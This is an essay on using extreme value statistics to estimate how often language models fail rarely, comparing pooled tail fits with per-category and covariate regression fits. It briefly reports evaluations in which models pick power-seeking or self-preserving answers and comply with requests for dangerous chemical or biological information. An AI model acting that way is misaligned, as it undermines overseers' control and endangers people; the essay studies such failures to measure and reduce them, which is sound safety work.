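# Estimating rare AI failures by prompt category and covariate

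## Rare failures and the tail of a test sample

Developers usually test a large language model on a fixed set of prompts before release. Some of the failures that matter most are rare. A model might give usable instructions for a weapon in one conversation out of a million, or an agent might delete the wrong files once in a hundred thousand sessions. The test may well contain none of these failures, so developers have to extrapolate from it to estimate how often they will happen in real use. Hydrologists and insurers have long faced the same problem with floods and large claims. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for modeling the highest values in a sample and extrapolating beyond the highest one observed.

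A developer can fit one such pattern to all test prompts together, which is called a pooled fit. Or the developer can sort the prompts into categories (by language, task, length or access to tools), estimate the extremes of each category, and combine the results, weighted by how often each category occurs in use. An influential 2025 forecast uses a pooled fit, and its errors make up much of the case for using categories.

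### How little a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to about 5% at p = 0.003. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a thousand. The result is compatible with a rate of three in a thousand, which would mean about 30,000 failures over ten million uses, and with a rate of one in ten million, which would mean about one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million random prompts without a failure.

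In practice, the gap between test and deployment sizes is even wider. Anthropic's plain-language research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes evaluations with thousands of examples and deployments with billions of queries a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

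One way around this is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common, then weights each draw by how much rarer it is under the real one. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared this with extrapolation on models of one to four layers, for outputs whose true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Given about 65,000 model runs, importance sampling did best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations also beat plain sampling, though the simplest version only barely did. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to harmful outputs in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. But the method depends on finding failures to sample, which ARC notes may be intractable. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures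 may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation can start from near misses instead of actual failures.

### Scores in place of pass and fail

A pass/fail record has the same entry for a prompt the model always refuses and a prompt on which it would fail once in 500 attempts. A continuous severity score, where higher means worse, separates the two. The developer picks a failure level z, above which a score counts as a failure, and estimates how often scores will exceed it. Even when none of 1,000 test scores reaches z, the highest few dozen show how quickly scores become rarer as severity rises.

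For language models, a natural score comes from the model's own randomness. Most systems sample their text, so the same prompt can produce many refusals and then a compliant answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the tester can instead compute the probability in a single pass from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. This takes much less computation, but it misses every other wording of the same harmful content.

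A score of this kind helps only if near misses are related to failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores, even with a better curve.

### The two limiting distributions

Call the score Y and choose a threshold u that is high but that a fair number of test scores still pass. The amount by which a score passes u is its exceedance. For a large majority of well-known distributions, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, set out, exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Its survival function, the probability that an exceedance is larger than y, is

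(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where the scale σ > 0 sets how spread out the exceedances are and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. (Some texts write γ for ξ.) At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. Above zero the tail is heavy and decays like a power of y. Below zero the tail stops: no score can lie above u + σ/|ξ|.

If a share p_u of all scores passes the threshold, the probability of a failure is approximately

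P(Y > z) ≈ p_u · (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and the score that one prompt in n exceeds is u + (σ/ξ)·[(n·p_u)^ξ − 1]. At ξ = 0 this last expression turns into u + σ·log(n·p_u), so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the expected worst score by the same amount.

The shape parameter ξ strongly affects estimates far beyond the data. If ξ = 0, about 4.5 in 100,000 exceedances reach a failure level that lies ten times the scale parameter above the threshold. If ξ = 0.2, about 4 in 1,000 do, some ninety times as many, and if ξ = −0.1, none do. But the shape is hard to estimate. In large samples, the standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. With a hundred exceedances and ξ near zero, the standard error is near 0.1, so a tester could not reliably tell these three cases apart.

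Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, encountered this problem in toxicity scores from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. With 2,000 prompts and the threshold at the 95th percentile, which leaves 100 exceedances, the estimated shape was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the estimate to 0.97. The small samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts per condition the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Lowering the threshold gives more exceedances but includes scores that the GPD approximates less well, which Engelke and colleagues describe as a trade-off between bias and variance.

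Scores with an upper limit can also distort the tail fit. The toxicity classifier in Zhou's study returns a number between 0 and 1, and many clearly toxic responses score just under 1. On these raw scores, the estimated GPD shapes for four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies a tail with no upper limit and cannot be right for a score that stops at 1. Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which maps the interval onto the whole number line. At the 99th percentile, the GPD now passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models, with shapes between −0.18 and 0.

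The other limiting distribution describes maxima. Split the data into blocks of n scores, keep the highest score from each, then centre and rescale these maxima. Under the same conditions their distribution approaches the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), with distribution function

exp{−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)}

and the same shape ξ as the GPD. The case ξ = 0 is the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)). Hydrologists often use blocks of a year. Test prompts have no such natural unit, and keeping one score per block throws away useful high scores, so threshold methods usually suit them better. But the worst of n deployment prompts is itself a block maximum, which is how the Gumbel distribution enters the 2025 forecast.

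### The pooled forecast

Jones and colleagues start with m test prompts and ask how bad the worst of a much larger number n will be. They compute each prompt's elicitation probability p and convert it to the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, one half becomes 0.37, and 0.9 becomes 2.25. The conversion keeps the order of the prompts and, like the logit, removes the ceiling at 1. They then take the ten highest scores and set each against the logarithm of its estimated survival probability, S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher. For the i-th highest score this share is about i/(m + 1). (Schwarzer and Niekum inferred that convention from the published plot.) Least squares gives a straight line through the ten points:

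log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. Setting the survival probability to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a, and exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns that score back into a probability. With 1,000 test prompts the ten points run from the one-in-a-hundred prompt to the one-in-a-thousand prompt. A forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the line by two more factors of ten.

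A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, which is a GPD with ξ fixed at 0 and σ = −1/a. Fixing ξ avoids a noisy estimate of the shape, but the forecast then depends on the assumption that the shape is zero. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of training effort. Searching through more prompts for the worst one resembles putting more effort into optimization. They offer the analogy as intuition and rely on the experiments for further support.

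The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out dangerous information. The team split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. As a comparison they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ (equivalently, a log-normal to −log p), which extrapolates from average behaviour instead of from the highest scores. They forecast three quantities, with the error in each case measured in orders of magnitude:

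| Quantity forecast | Straight line through top ten | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty, yet 72% of these forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The error fell by 0.68 as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. The line also tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

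Most of these runs measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often models choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). On single questions, their method's average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The two methods performed about equally well on averages over random sets of questions.

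These models are old. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2025, and its *Model deprecations* lists April 20, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude 3 Haiku. The deployment sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, a much smaller gap than a developer faces.

### One distribution for test and deployment

The forecast depends on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they studied only changes in the number of prompts, and not changes in the type of prompt. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users apply models in new settings.

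Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a kind of prompt that deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the line then describes only the common prompts and tends to under-predict the worst case, as it does when the true tail is heavier than exponential. They tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by a transform of the probability that the response opens with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked for its large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

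The line erred mostly on the high side in one study and on the low side in the other. This is partly because ranking noise alone pushes a line through ten points slightly upward, as Schwarzer and Niekum work out. The difference in prompts probably matters more. In the 2025 experiment, one model wrote all the prompts about a given substance from one set of instructions, so they were much alike, whereas real users' prompts vary widely.

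Categories address this mixing directly. Divide all prompts into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Let w_k be category k's share of real use, and S_k(z) the probability that a prompt from category k scores above the failure level. Then

P(Y > z) = Σ_k w_k S_k(z)

This identity is exact for any division into categories. The weights w_k make up the deployment mix. A pooled fit implicitly uses the test set's shares instead, and if those differ from the deployment shares, more test data will not correct the pooled estimate. If each category's tail is fitted separately, a developer can change the weights and recompute the estimate. This still assumes that test and deployment prompts follow the same distribution within each category, which is more plausible than assuming it for the pooled sample.

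The identity also explains why a pooled line can bend. If each category had a straight line on the log-survival plot but the slopes differed, the pooled curve would flatten toward the shallowest slope as scores rose, and a line fitted to the observed part would run too low beyond it. This happens because the weights stay fixed as z rises while each S_k(z) shrinks at its own rate, so the category with the slowest-decaying tail eventually contributes the most, however small its share of use. A category with one percent of the prompts can then account for most of the failures, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would include only about ten from it.

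## Fitting a separate tail for each category

The most direct way to use categories is to analyze the tail of each one separately and then add up the results. For each category, the developer scores the prompts, sets a threshold, fits a GPD to the exceedances, and checks the fit. Hydrologists already do this for locations. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) gives the example of a rainfall map for California, Oregon and Washington, which requires a threshold and a fitted tail at each of hundreds of stations. But a small category of prompts may have only a few dozen scores, while a rain gauge often has decades of daily records.

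### Choosing the score

The same failure level z applies to all categories, so a given score has to mean the same thing in each. If an automated judge marks answers in one language more harshly than in another, the fitted tails will differ even when the model behaves equally well in both.

The score must also be able to keep rising as behaviour gets worse. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. It measures length by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model generates), which has no built-in maximum. For repetition, it computes the share of sequences of length two, three and four that are distinct within the answer, multiplies the three shares, and subtracts the product from 1. This score cannot exceed 1, so a developer would apply the logit transform before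 fitting a GPD to it. Instead of fitting a GPD, Eshra and colleagues sampled in stages, moving toward prompts with progressively worse answers. Their estimated probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as the model.

A judge with only a few possible scores is harder to use, because no transform can turn a few values into a smooth tail. Angell and colleagues used a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75, and estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful response. This elicitation probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and it separates queries that look identical in a single run. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to only 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose its most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per query, 74.0% of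 the queries produced at least one harmful response.

### Setting the threshold and checking the fit

Many analysts set the threshold at the 95th percentile. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than forty ways to choose it and call a fixed percentage inappropriate. The GPD is a limiting distribution, so as the sample grows, the share of scores above the threshold should shrink, although the number of exceedances still rises. A category with 100,000 scores can therefore use a higher percentile than one with 1,000. They suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances for any fit, which is far too few to estimate the shape precisely.

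If a threshold u is high enough that its exceedances follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ, then exceedances of any higher threshold v follow a GPD with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). The developer can therefore refit the tail at several thresholds and look for the one above which the estimate of ξ stays roughly constant. This takes judgement, because fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and the estimates grow noisier as the threshold rises.

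Sometimes the estimate of ξ never stabilises as the threshold rises. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, discuss 154 measurements from the River Nidd, a standard hard case. Low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5, which means a very heavy tail, while high thresholds give about −0.5, which means a tail that stops at a fixed maximum. They resample the exceedances many times, refit the GPD each time, and choose the threshold where fitted and observed quantiles agree best on average. In simulations, confidence intervals that treated the chosen threshold as known were considerably too narrow, so they repeat the choice of threshold within the resampling, which widens the intervals to roughly the right size.

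A stable estimate of the failure rate matters more than stable parameters. For summer rainfall in Padova, Belzile and Davison found that the shape estimate varied considerably with the threshold, while the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. A developer should therefore also plot the estimated failure rate against the threshold, separately for each category.

A further check is a goodness-of-fit test, usually the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the data and the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the tails. Belzile and Davison note that its standard tables hold only for unrounded data, so the tables can't be used when a judge scores in whole or half points. Jones and colleagues left both such tests and uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to future work.

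### Two categories, worked through

Let p_k be the share of category k's prompts that pass its threshold u_k. With known weights (errors in the weights are a separate problem), the overall failure rate is

P(Y > z) ≈ Σ_k w_k · p_k · (1 + ξ_k(z − u_k)/σ_k)^(−1/ξ_k)

Suppose category A makes up 99% of use and category B the other 1%. In both, 5% of prompts exceed the same threshold, and the exceedances are exponential, with mean 1 in A and 2 in B. The failure level is 15 above the threshold.

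| | Share of use | Share passing threshold | Chance that an exceedance reaches 15 | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Category B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 1 | 0.05 | | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

B accounts for 95% of the failures. The pooled exceedances have a mean of 1.01, and a single exponential with that mean gives a failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 16 times too low. Over 100 million uses, the developer would expect about two failures and get 29. Letting the shape vary does not help much, because a GPD with the same mean and variance as the pooled exceedances has ξ ≈ 0.01 and still gives a rate seven times too low.

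This would be hard to see in the pooled data. B's contribution overtakes A's only at 9.2 above the threshold, a level that about one prompt in 100,000 exceeds. A test of 10,000 prompts would usually contain none that high, and a single exponential would seem to fit well.

### The cost of splitting the data

These figures assume that the developer knows B's mean exactly. In practice the developer has to estimate it, with a standard error equal to the mean divided by √n, where n is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances from B, the standard error is 10% of the mean. An estimate of 2.2 instead of 2 doubles B's estimated failure rate, and an estimate of 1.8 cuts it by more than half. The error grows this much because the failure level lies 7.5 means above the threshold, so raising the mean from 2 to 2.2 changes the chance that an exceedance reaches that level from exp(−7.5) to about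 exp(−6.8).

Getting 100 exceedances takes 2,000 prompts from B. A test that draws prompts at random from real use needs 200,000 prompts to include 2,000 from B. A random test of 10,000 would contain only about five exceedances from B. An estimate one standard error too high would then make B's failure rate ten times too high, and one standard error too low would make it more than 400 times too low, so the separate fits can easily be further off than the pooled fit. At 200,000 prompts, the separate fits are typically within a factor of about two of the true rate, while the pooled exponential is still 16 times too low.

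This still assumes that B's tail is exponential. If the shape ξ is also estimated from 100 exceedances, it has a standard error of about 0.1. Under the large-sample formulas, one standard error in B's failure rate is then a factor of about nine, including the errors in both scale and shape, compared with a factor of two for the exponential. Belzile and Davison note that maximum likelihood estimates can also have a large bias in small samples. Partial pooling, which pulls each category's estimate toward those of the others, can reduce the random error.

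Detecting that B's tail is more spread out than A's takes far less data than estimating how often B will fail. If both tails are exponential, A has plenty of data, and B's mean is twice A's, about 16 exceedances from B give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Zhou's requirements for comparing shapes

Differences in shape are much harder to detect. Zhou worked out how many exceedances each of two groups needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ in ξ at the 5% level:

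n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For ξ near zero this is about 15.7/Δ². Zhou's groups were language models given the same prompts, but the formula also applies to two categories of prompts given to one model. The last column below adds the size of a random test in which one category makes up 1% of the prompts.

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per group | Prompts per group, 95th-percentile threshold | Random test prompts, category at 1% |
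|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 12.6 million |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 6.4 million |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 3.1 million |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 0.8 million |

The same reasoning explains why the gap of 0.28 in Zhou's small pilot nearly disappeared in the larger run. With 100 exceedances per condition and shapes as high as the pilot's, the standard error of a difference is about 0.25, so a gap of 0.28 could easily arise by chance.

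Before the large runs, Zhou set conditions for claiming that two models differ in shape. Each model needs at least 500 exceedances and must pass the Anderson–Darling test. Its estimated shape must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points either way. The 95% intervals for the two shapes must not overlap, and the estimates must differ by more than 0.10. The two models must also have nearly the same average score and nearly the same average over their worst tenth of responses, because Zhou wanted to know whether the shape adds anything to those simpler measures. A developer fitting a separate tail for each category can drop this last condition.

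The stability condition mattered after Zhou applied the logit transform, which removed the apparent heavy tails in the toxicity scores. (The raw scores were also unstable. For Mistral-Nemo, the fitted shape was 1.21 at the 95th percentile and −1.01 at the 99th.) Of five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile, only the 97th produced a positive result. There, the fitted shapes for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and they met every condition except stability. A developer with ten categories has 45 pairs to compare, or 225 comparisons across five thresholds, so a few such chance results are likely.

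None of the six pairs of models met all the conditions. Only one pair had average scores similar enough to qualify at the 99th percentile, and its shapes differed by 0.095. This is weak evidence that the shapes are equal, because in Zhou's simulations the full rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The detection rate reached 80% only for a difference of about 0.15.

Zhou also tried a second score, the average improbability of each response according to a judge model. This score has no upper limit, yet the GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. The highest scores came from pieces of code, website boilerplate and stray end markers mixed in with ordinary prose. Zhou suggests either scoring a single type of content, which amounts to fitting by category, or fitting a mixture of tails, but tested neither.

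### Error severity by subject

The closest thing to a comparison of tails across prompt categories comes from Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*. The benchmark has 10,000 factual questions, with 1,250 in each of eight subject domains, and Wang put them to 21 open-weight models. Other language models judged the severity of each error in half-point steps, up to 4 for an answer that is largely invented. Wang borrowed a measure from seismology, the slope b in

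log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or more. A smaller b means that severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. Above a chosen cut-off, the formula describes an exponential tail with mean 0.43/b. In GPD terms, it fixes the shape at zero and lets only the scale differ.

Averaged over the models, finance had the heaviest tail, with a slope of 0.841, followed by the domain labelled BIO at 0.849. Law had the lightest, at 1.023, although Wang had expected otherwise. A Friedman test, which compares how the models rank the domains, rejected the hypothesis that all eight have the same slope (p = 0.026). But Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.108. With 21 models, that means the average correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.06.

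Wang concludes that the effect of a domain is specific to each model. If so, a developer has to refit the tail of every category for each new model. But sampling noise could explain much of the disagreement. The median model had 171 errors above its cut-off across all domains, or about 21 per domain if they divide evenly. The standard error of a slope is then about 22%, as large as the gap between finance and law.

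The evidence is weak by Zhou's conditions. Only five of the 21 models had 500 or more errors above the cut-off, even with all domains combined. Two of them had more than 5,000, but only because their cut-off was 0.5, which counts every error as part of the tail. The sample-size condition is stricter than necessary here, since b can be estimated without estimating the shape. The exponential form is also doubtful, because when Wang fitted five families of distributions to all the errors, the exponential fitted best for only four models. With a cut-off of 2.5, the most common choice, the tail has only four possible scores, so a goodness-of-fit test is not very informative. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale with so few steps cannot support claims about a limiting tail.

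The results also change with the threshold. Wang chose each model's threshold by minimizing the distance between the data and the fitted curve. Belzile and Davison report that this method tends to set thresholds too high for power-law tails. With these thresholds, larger models had heavier tails among those that use all their parameters at once, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. With a common threshold of 1.5, the correlation became +0.84. Wang's interpretation is that larger models make fewer small errors but a relatively larger share of extreme ones. That may be right, but a developer who compared categories this way could reverse their order by changing the threshold.

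Simple counts of severe errors avoid this problem. Wang compared models with nearly equal overall error rates and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found 58 pairs that differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3 or more. Such errors occurred between about 3,000 and 63,000 times per million questions, often enough to count without extrapolation, but failures that occur once per million questions would be too rare for the benchmark to count.

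Wang tested one extrapolation from easy questions to hard ones, using slopes fitted to the two easiest of five difficulty levels to predict the number of severe errors on the two hardest. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for four models and was too low for the other 17. The slopes were similar, averaging 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. In the formula for the overall failure rate, this is mainly a difference in p_k, the share of prompts that pass the threshold. That share is much easier to estimate than the tail beyond the threshold. With 1,000 prompts from a category and a true share of 5%, the standard error is about 14% of that share, and an error of that size changes the category's estimated failure rate by only 14%.

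## Regression models for the tail parameters

A test that covers ten languages, five ranges of context length, and sessions with and without tools has 100 categories. Fitting each category separately means estimating 100 sets of threshold, scale and shape, and most categories would have too few exceedances to estimate any of these precisely. A regression model fits all the categories together by letting the tail parameters depend on covariates, the measured features of each prompt. If longer contexts stretch the tail by about the same factor in every language, prompts in all ten languages help to estimate that factor.

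### One likelihood for all prompts

Davison and Smith proposed GPD regression in 1990, as *Constant versus Covariate Dependent Threshold in the Peaks-Over Threshold Method* (2018) recounts. Each prompt has covariates x₁, …, x_d, and the scale and shape of the tail are functions of them:

log σ(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

ξ(x) = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_d x_d

The logarithm keeps the scale positive and makes the effects multiply, so a coefficient of 0.1 raises the scale by about 10.5% for each unit of the covariate. The developer chooses the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood of the exceedances yᵢ:

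ℓ(β, γ) = −Σᵢ { log σ(xᵢ) + (1 + 1/ξ(xᵢ)) · log(1 + ξ(xᵢ)yᵢ/σ(xᵢ)) }

At ξ = 0 each term in the sum becomes log σ(xᵢ) + yᵢ/σ(xᵢ).

If the only covariates are indicators for the 100 categories, the regression is equivalent to fitting each category separately. Using language, tool access and the logarithm of context length as covariates, without interactions, reduces the number of coefficients for the scale from 100 to 12. The developer then has to assume that tool access multiplies the scale by the same factor in Korean as in English.

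The probability that a prompt with covariates x leads to a failure is then

P(Y > z | x) ≈ p(x) · (1 + ξ(x)(z − u(x))/σ(x))^(−1/ξ(x))

where u(x) is the threshold and p(x) is the share of such prompts that pass it. Averaging this probability over the prompts in real use gives the overall failure rate.

### When only the worst score survives

Some test logs keep only the worst score from each session. These scores are block maxima, so the GEV replaces the GPD. With a location μ(x) and a scale s(x), the probability that the worst score M stays below m is

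P(M ≤ m | x) = exp{−(1 + ξ(x)(m − μ(x))/s(x))^(−1/ξ(x))}

This version needs no threshold, but the covariates should stay roughly constant within a block. Within a session, the language usually stays the same, but the context length grows. Sessions also differ in length. With an exponential tail, doubling the number of responses raises the location by 0.69 times the scale, so the logarithm of the number of responses should be a covariate. A session of a dozen responses may also be too short for the GEV to approximate the distribution of its maximum well. If the developer has every score, GPD regression makes better use of them.

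Youngman (2020) introduces *evgam*, software for both kinds of regression, and applies them to 50 years of daily maximum temperatures from Fort Collins, Colorado. Twelve GEV fits, one for each calendar month, gave an estimate of 39.4°C for the temperature expected once in 100 years. A GPD whose threshold and scale varied with the time of year gave 39.1°C. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates extrapolate to only twice the length of the record.

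### A threshold that varies with the covariates

Northrop and Jonathan (2011), in *Threshold modelling of spatially-dependent non-stationary extremes with application to hurricane-induced wave heights*, give two reasons not to use the same threshold at every covariate value. A threshold high enough for the GPD to hold at one value may be too low at another. A constant threshold also tends to leave exceedances at only some values, which makes the covariate's effect hard to estimate.

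For example, suppose that half of 10,000 test prompts come from sessions with tools, and that scores in each half are normal with standard deviation 1 but average 2 points higher with tools. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of all scores, about 497 scores with tools exceed it, and about three without. If each half instead has its own threshold at its 95th percentile, 250 scores in each half exceed it.

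Quantile regression extends this to continuous covariates. It fits a function u(x) that a chosen share τ of scores should fall below, by minimizing

Σ_{yᵢ>u(xᵢ)} τ(yᵢ − u(xᵢ)) + Σ_{yᵢ<u(xᵢ)} (1 − τ)(u(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the full score. With τ = 0.95, the loss per point is 19 times as large for a score above the line as for a score below it, so the best line has about 5% of the scores above it. The share p(x) is then approximately constant.

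The developer still has to choose the threshold τ. For example, *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling*, a 2025 traffic study, tested thresholds from the 80th to the 95th percentile at three intersections and used the 85th in the end.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the threshold fixed and model the chance of passing it with logistic regression:

log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_d x_d

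*Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) explains that a model with a fixed threshold and a covariate-dependent scale and shape also needs a covariate-dependent exceedance probability p. Letting the threshold vary with the covariates moves this part of their effect into u(x). A developer who uses a fixed threshold and a single p for all prompts would miss any difference in how often categories reach the tail, which was the main difference between easy and hard questions in Wang's benchmark. Northrop and Jonathan consider it more logical to model the threshold than to model p. Logistic regression is still a useful check after fitting a quantile threshold, because no covariate should predict which scores exceed the threshold if it fits well.

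A varying threshold makes the scale coefficients harder to interpret. Because the GPD scale changes by ξ times any change in the threshold, a tool-use coefficient may partly reflect the higher threshold for tool-using sessions. Comparing P(Y > z | x) with and without tools avoids this problem. Northrop and Jonathan instead use a point process model, which describes how often scores pass the threshold and by how much, with GEV parameters that do not depend on the threshold. In that model, a constant p and a constant ξ imply

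u(x) = μ(x) + c·s(x)

for some constant c. A linear threshold therefore fits with a linear location and scale, but a log-linear scale generally calls for a curved threshold.

Northrop and Jonathan applied the method to simulated wave heights for 315 hurricanes at 72 sites in the Gulf of Mexico, covering 1900 to 2005. They set the threshold so that 40% of the storm peaks exceeded it, an unusually large share, because the data contained only the highest waves of each storm. The threshold ranged from 2.85 to 3.48 metres, and every site had between 123 and 130 exceedances. The regression usually gave narrower confidence intervals for extreme waves than separate fits at each site. It may have underestimated the extremes somewhat, because 113 peaks exceeded the estimated 105-year levels over the 105 years, when about 72 were expected. They did not consider this excessive, because one severe hurricane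 can produce exceedances at many sites.

### Why the shape is often constant

When Northrop and Jonathan let the shape parameter vary across the Gulf, the fit did not improve significantly (p = 0.30), so they used a single shape for all sites, estimated at 0.066. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.052 to 0.223, included both tails with a maximum and fairly heavy tails. When even the common shape is this uncertain, a non-significant test is weak evidence that all sites have the same shape.

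Analysts often hold the shape parameter constant because it is hard to estimate. If ten categories with 100 exceedances each share one shape near zero, the standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.1 to about 0.03.

If the categories really have different shapes, this precision is misleading. Suppose category A has an exponential tail, category B has ξ = 0.2, and both have a scale of 1 and the same number of exceedances. With plenty of data, a model with a separate scale for each category and a common shape settles on ξ ≈ 0.11, with scales of 0.91 for A and 1.08 for B. At a failure level 10 above the threshold, it gives the following results:

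| | True chance that an exceedance reaches 10 | Chance with a common shape | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 times too high |
| Category B | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 times too low |

An exceedance in B is about 90 times as likely to be a failure as one in A, but the model's estimate of this ratio is about two. If real use is split evenly between the categories and the same share of each passes the threshold, the errors largely cancel and the estimated overall rate is too low by a factor of 1.6. If A makes up 99% of use, the estimate is too high by a factor of nine. A model with a common shape can therefore give a reasonable overall rate for the test mix but a poor one when the deployment mix differs.

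By Zhou's formula, detecting this difference in shape takes about 393 exceedances per category. With fewer, a developer can refit the model with several plausible differences in shape and see how much the estimated failure rate changes.

Any such test also needs standard errors that account for related observations. Northrop and Jonathan's standard error for the shape parameter rose from 0.011 when they treated the sites as independent to 0.069 when they treated each hurricane as a cluster. Test prompts can also be related, for instance when a developer writes fifty variations on one template. Counting these as fifty independent prompts can make a chance difference look like a real covariate effect, so each template should form one cluster.

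### Smooth effects

A straight line may describe context length poorly. Failures might become more severe up to 50,000 tokens and then level off. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison (2005), in *Generalized additive modelling of sample extremes*, therefore replaced the linear terms with smooth curves:

log σ(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A flexible enough spline would follow every accident of the sample, so the fit maximizes the log-likelihood minus a penalty for roughness:

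ℓ(β) − ½ Σ_k λ_k β′S_kβ

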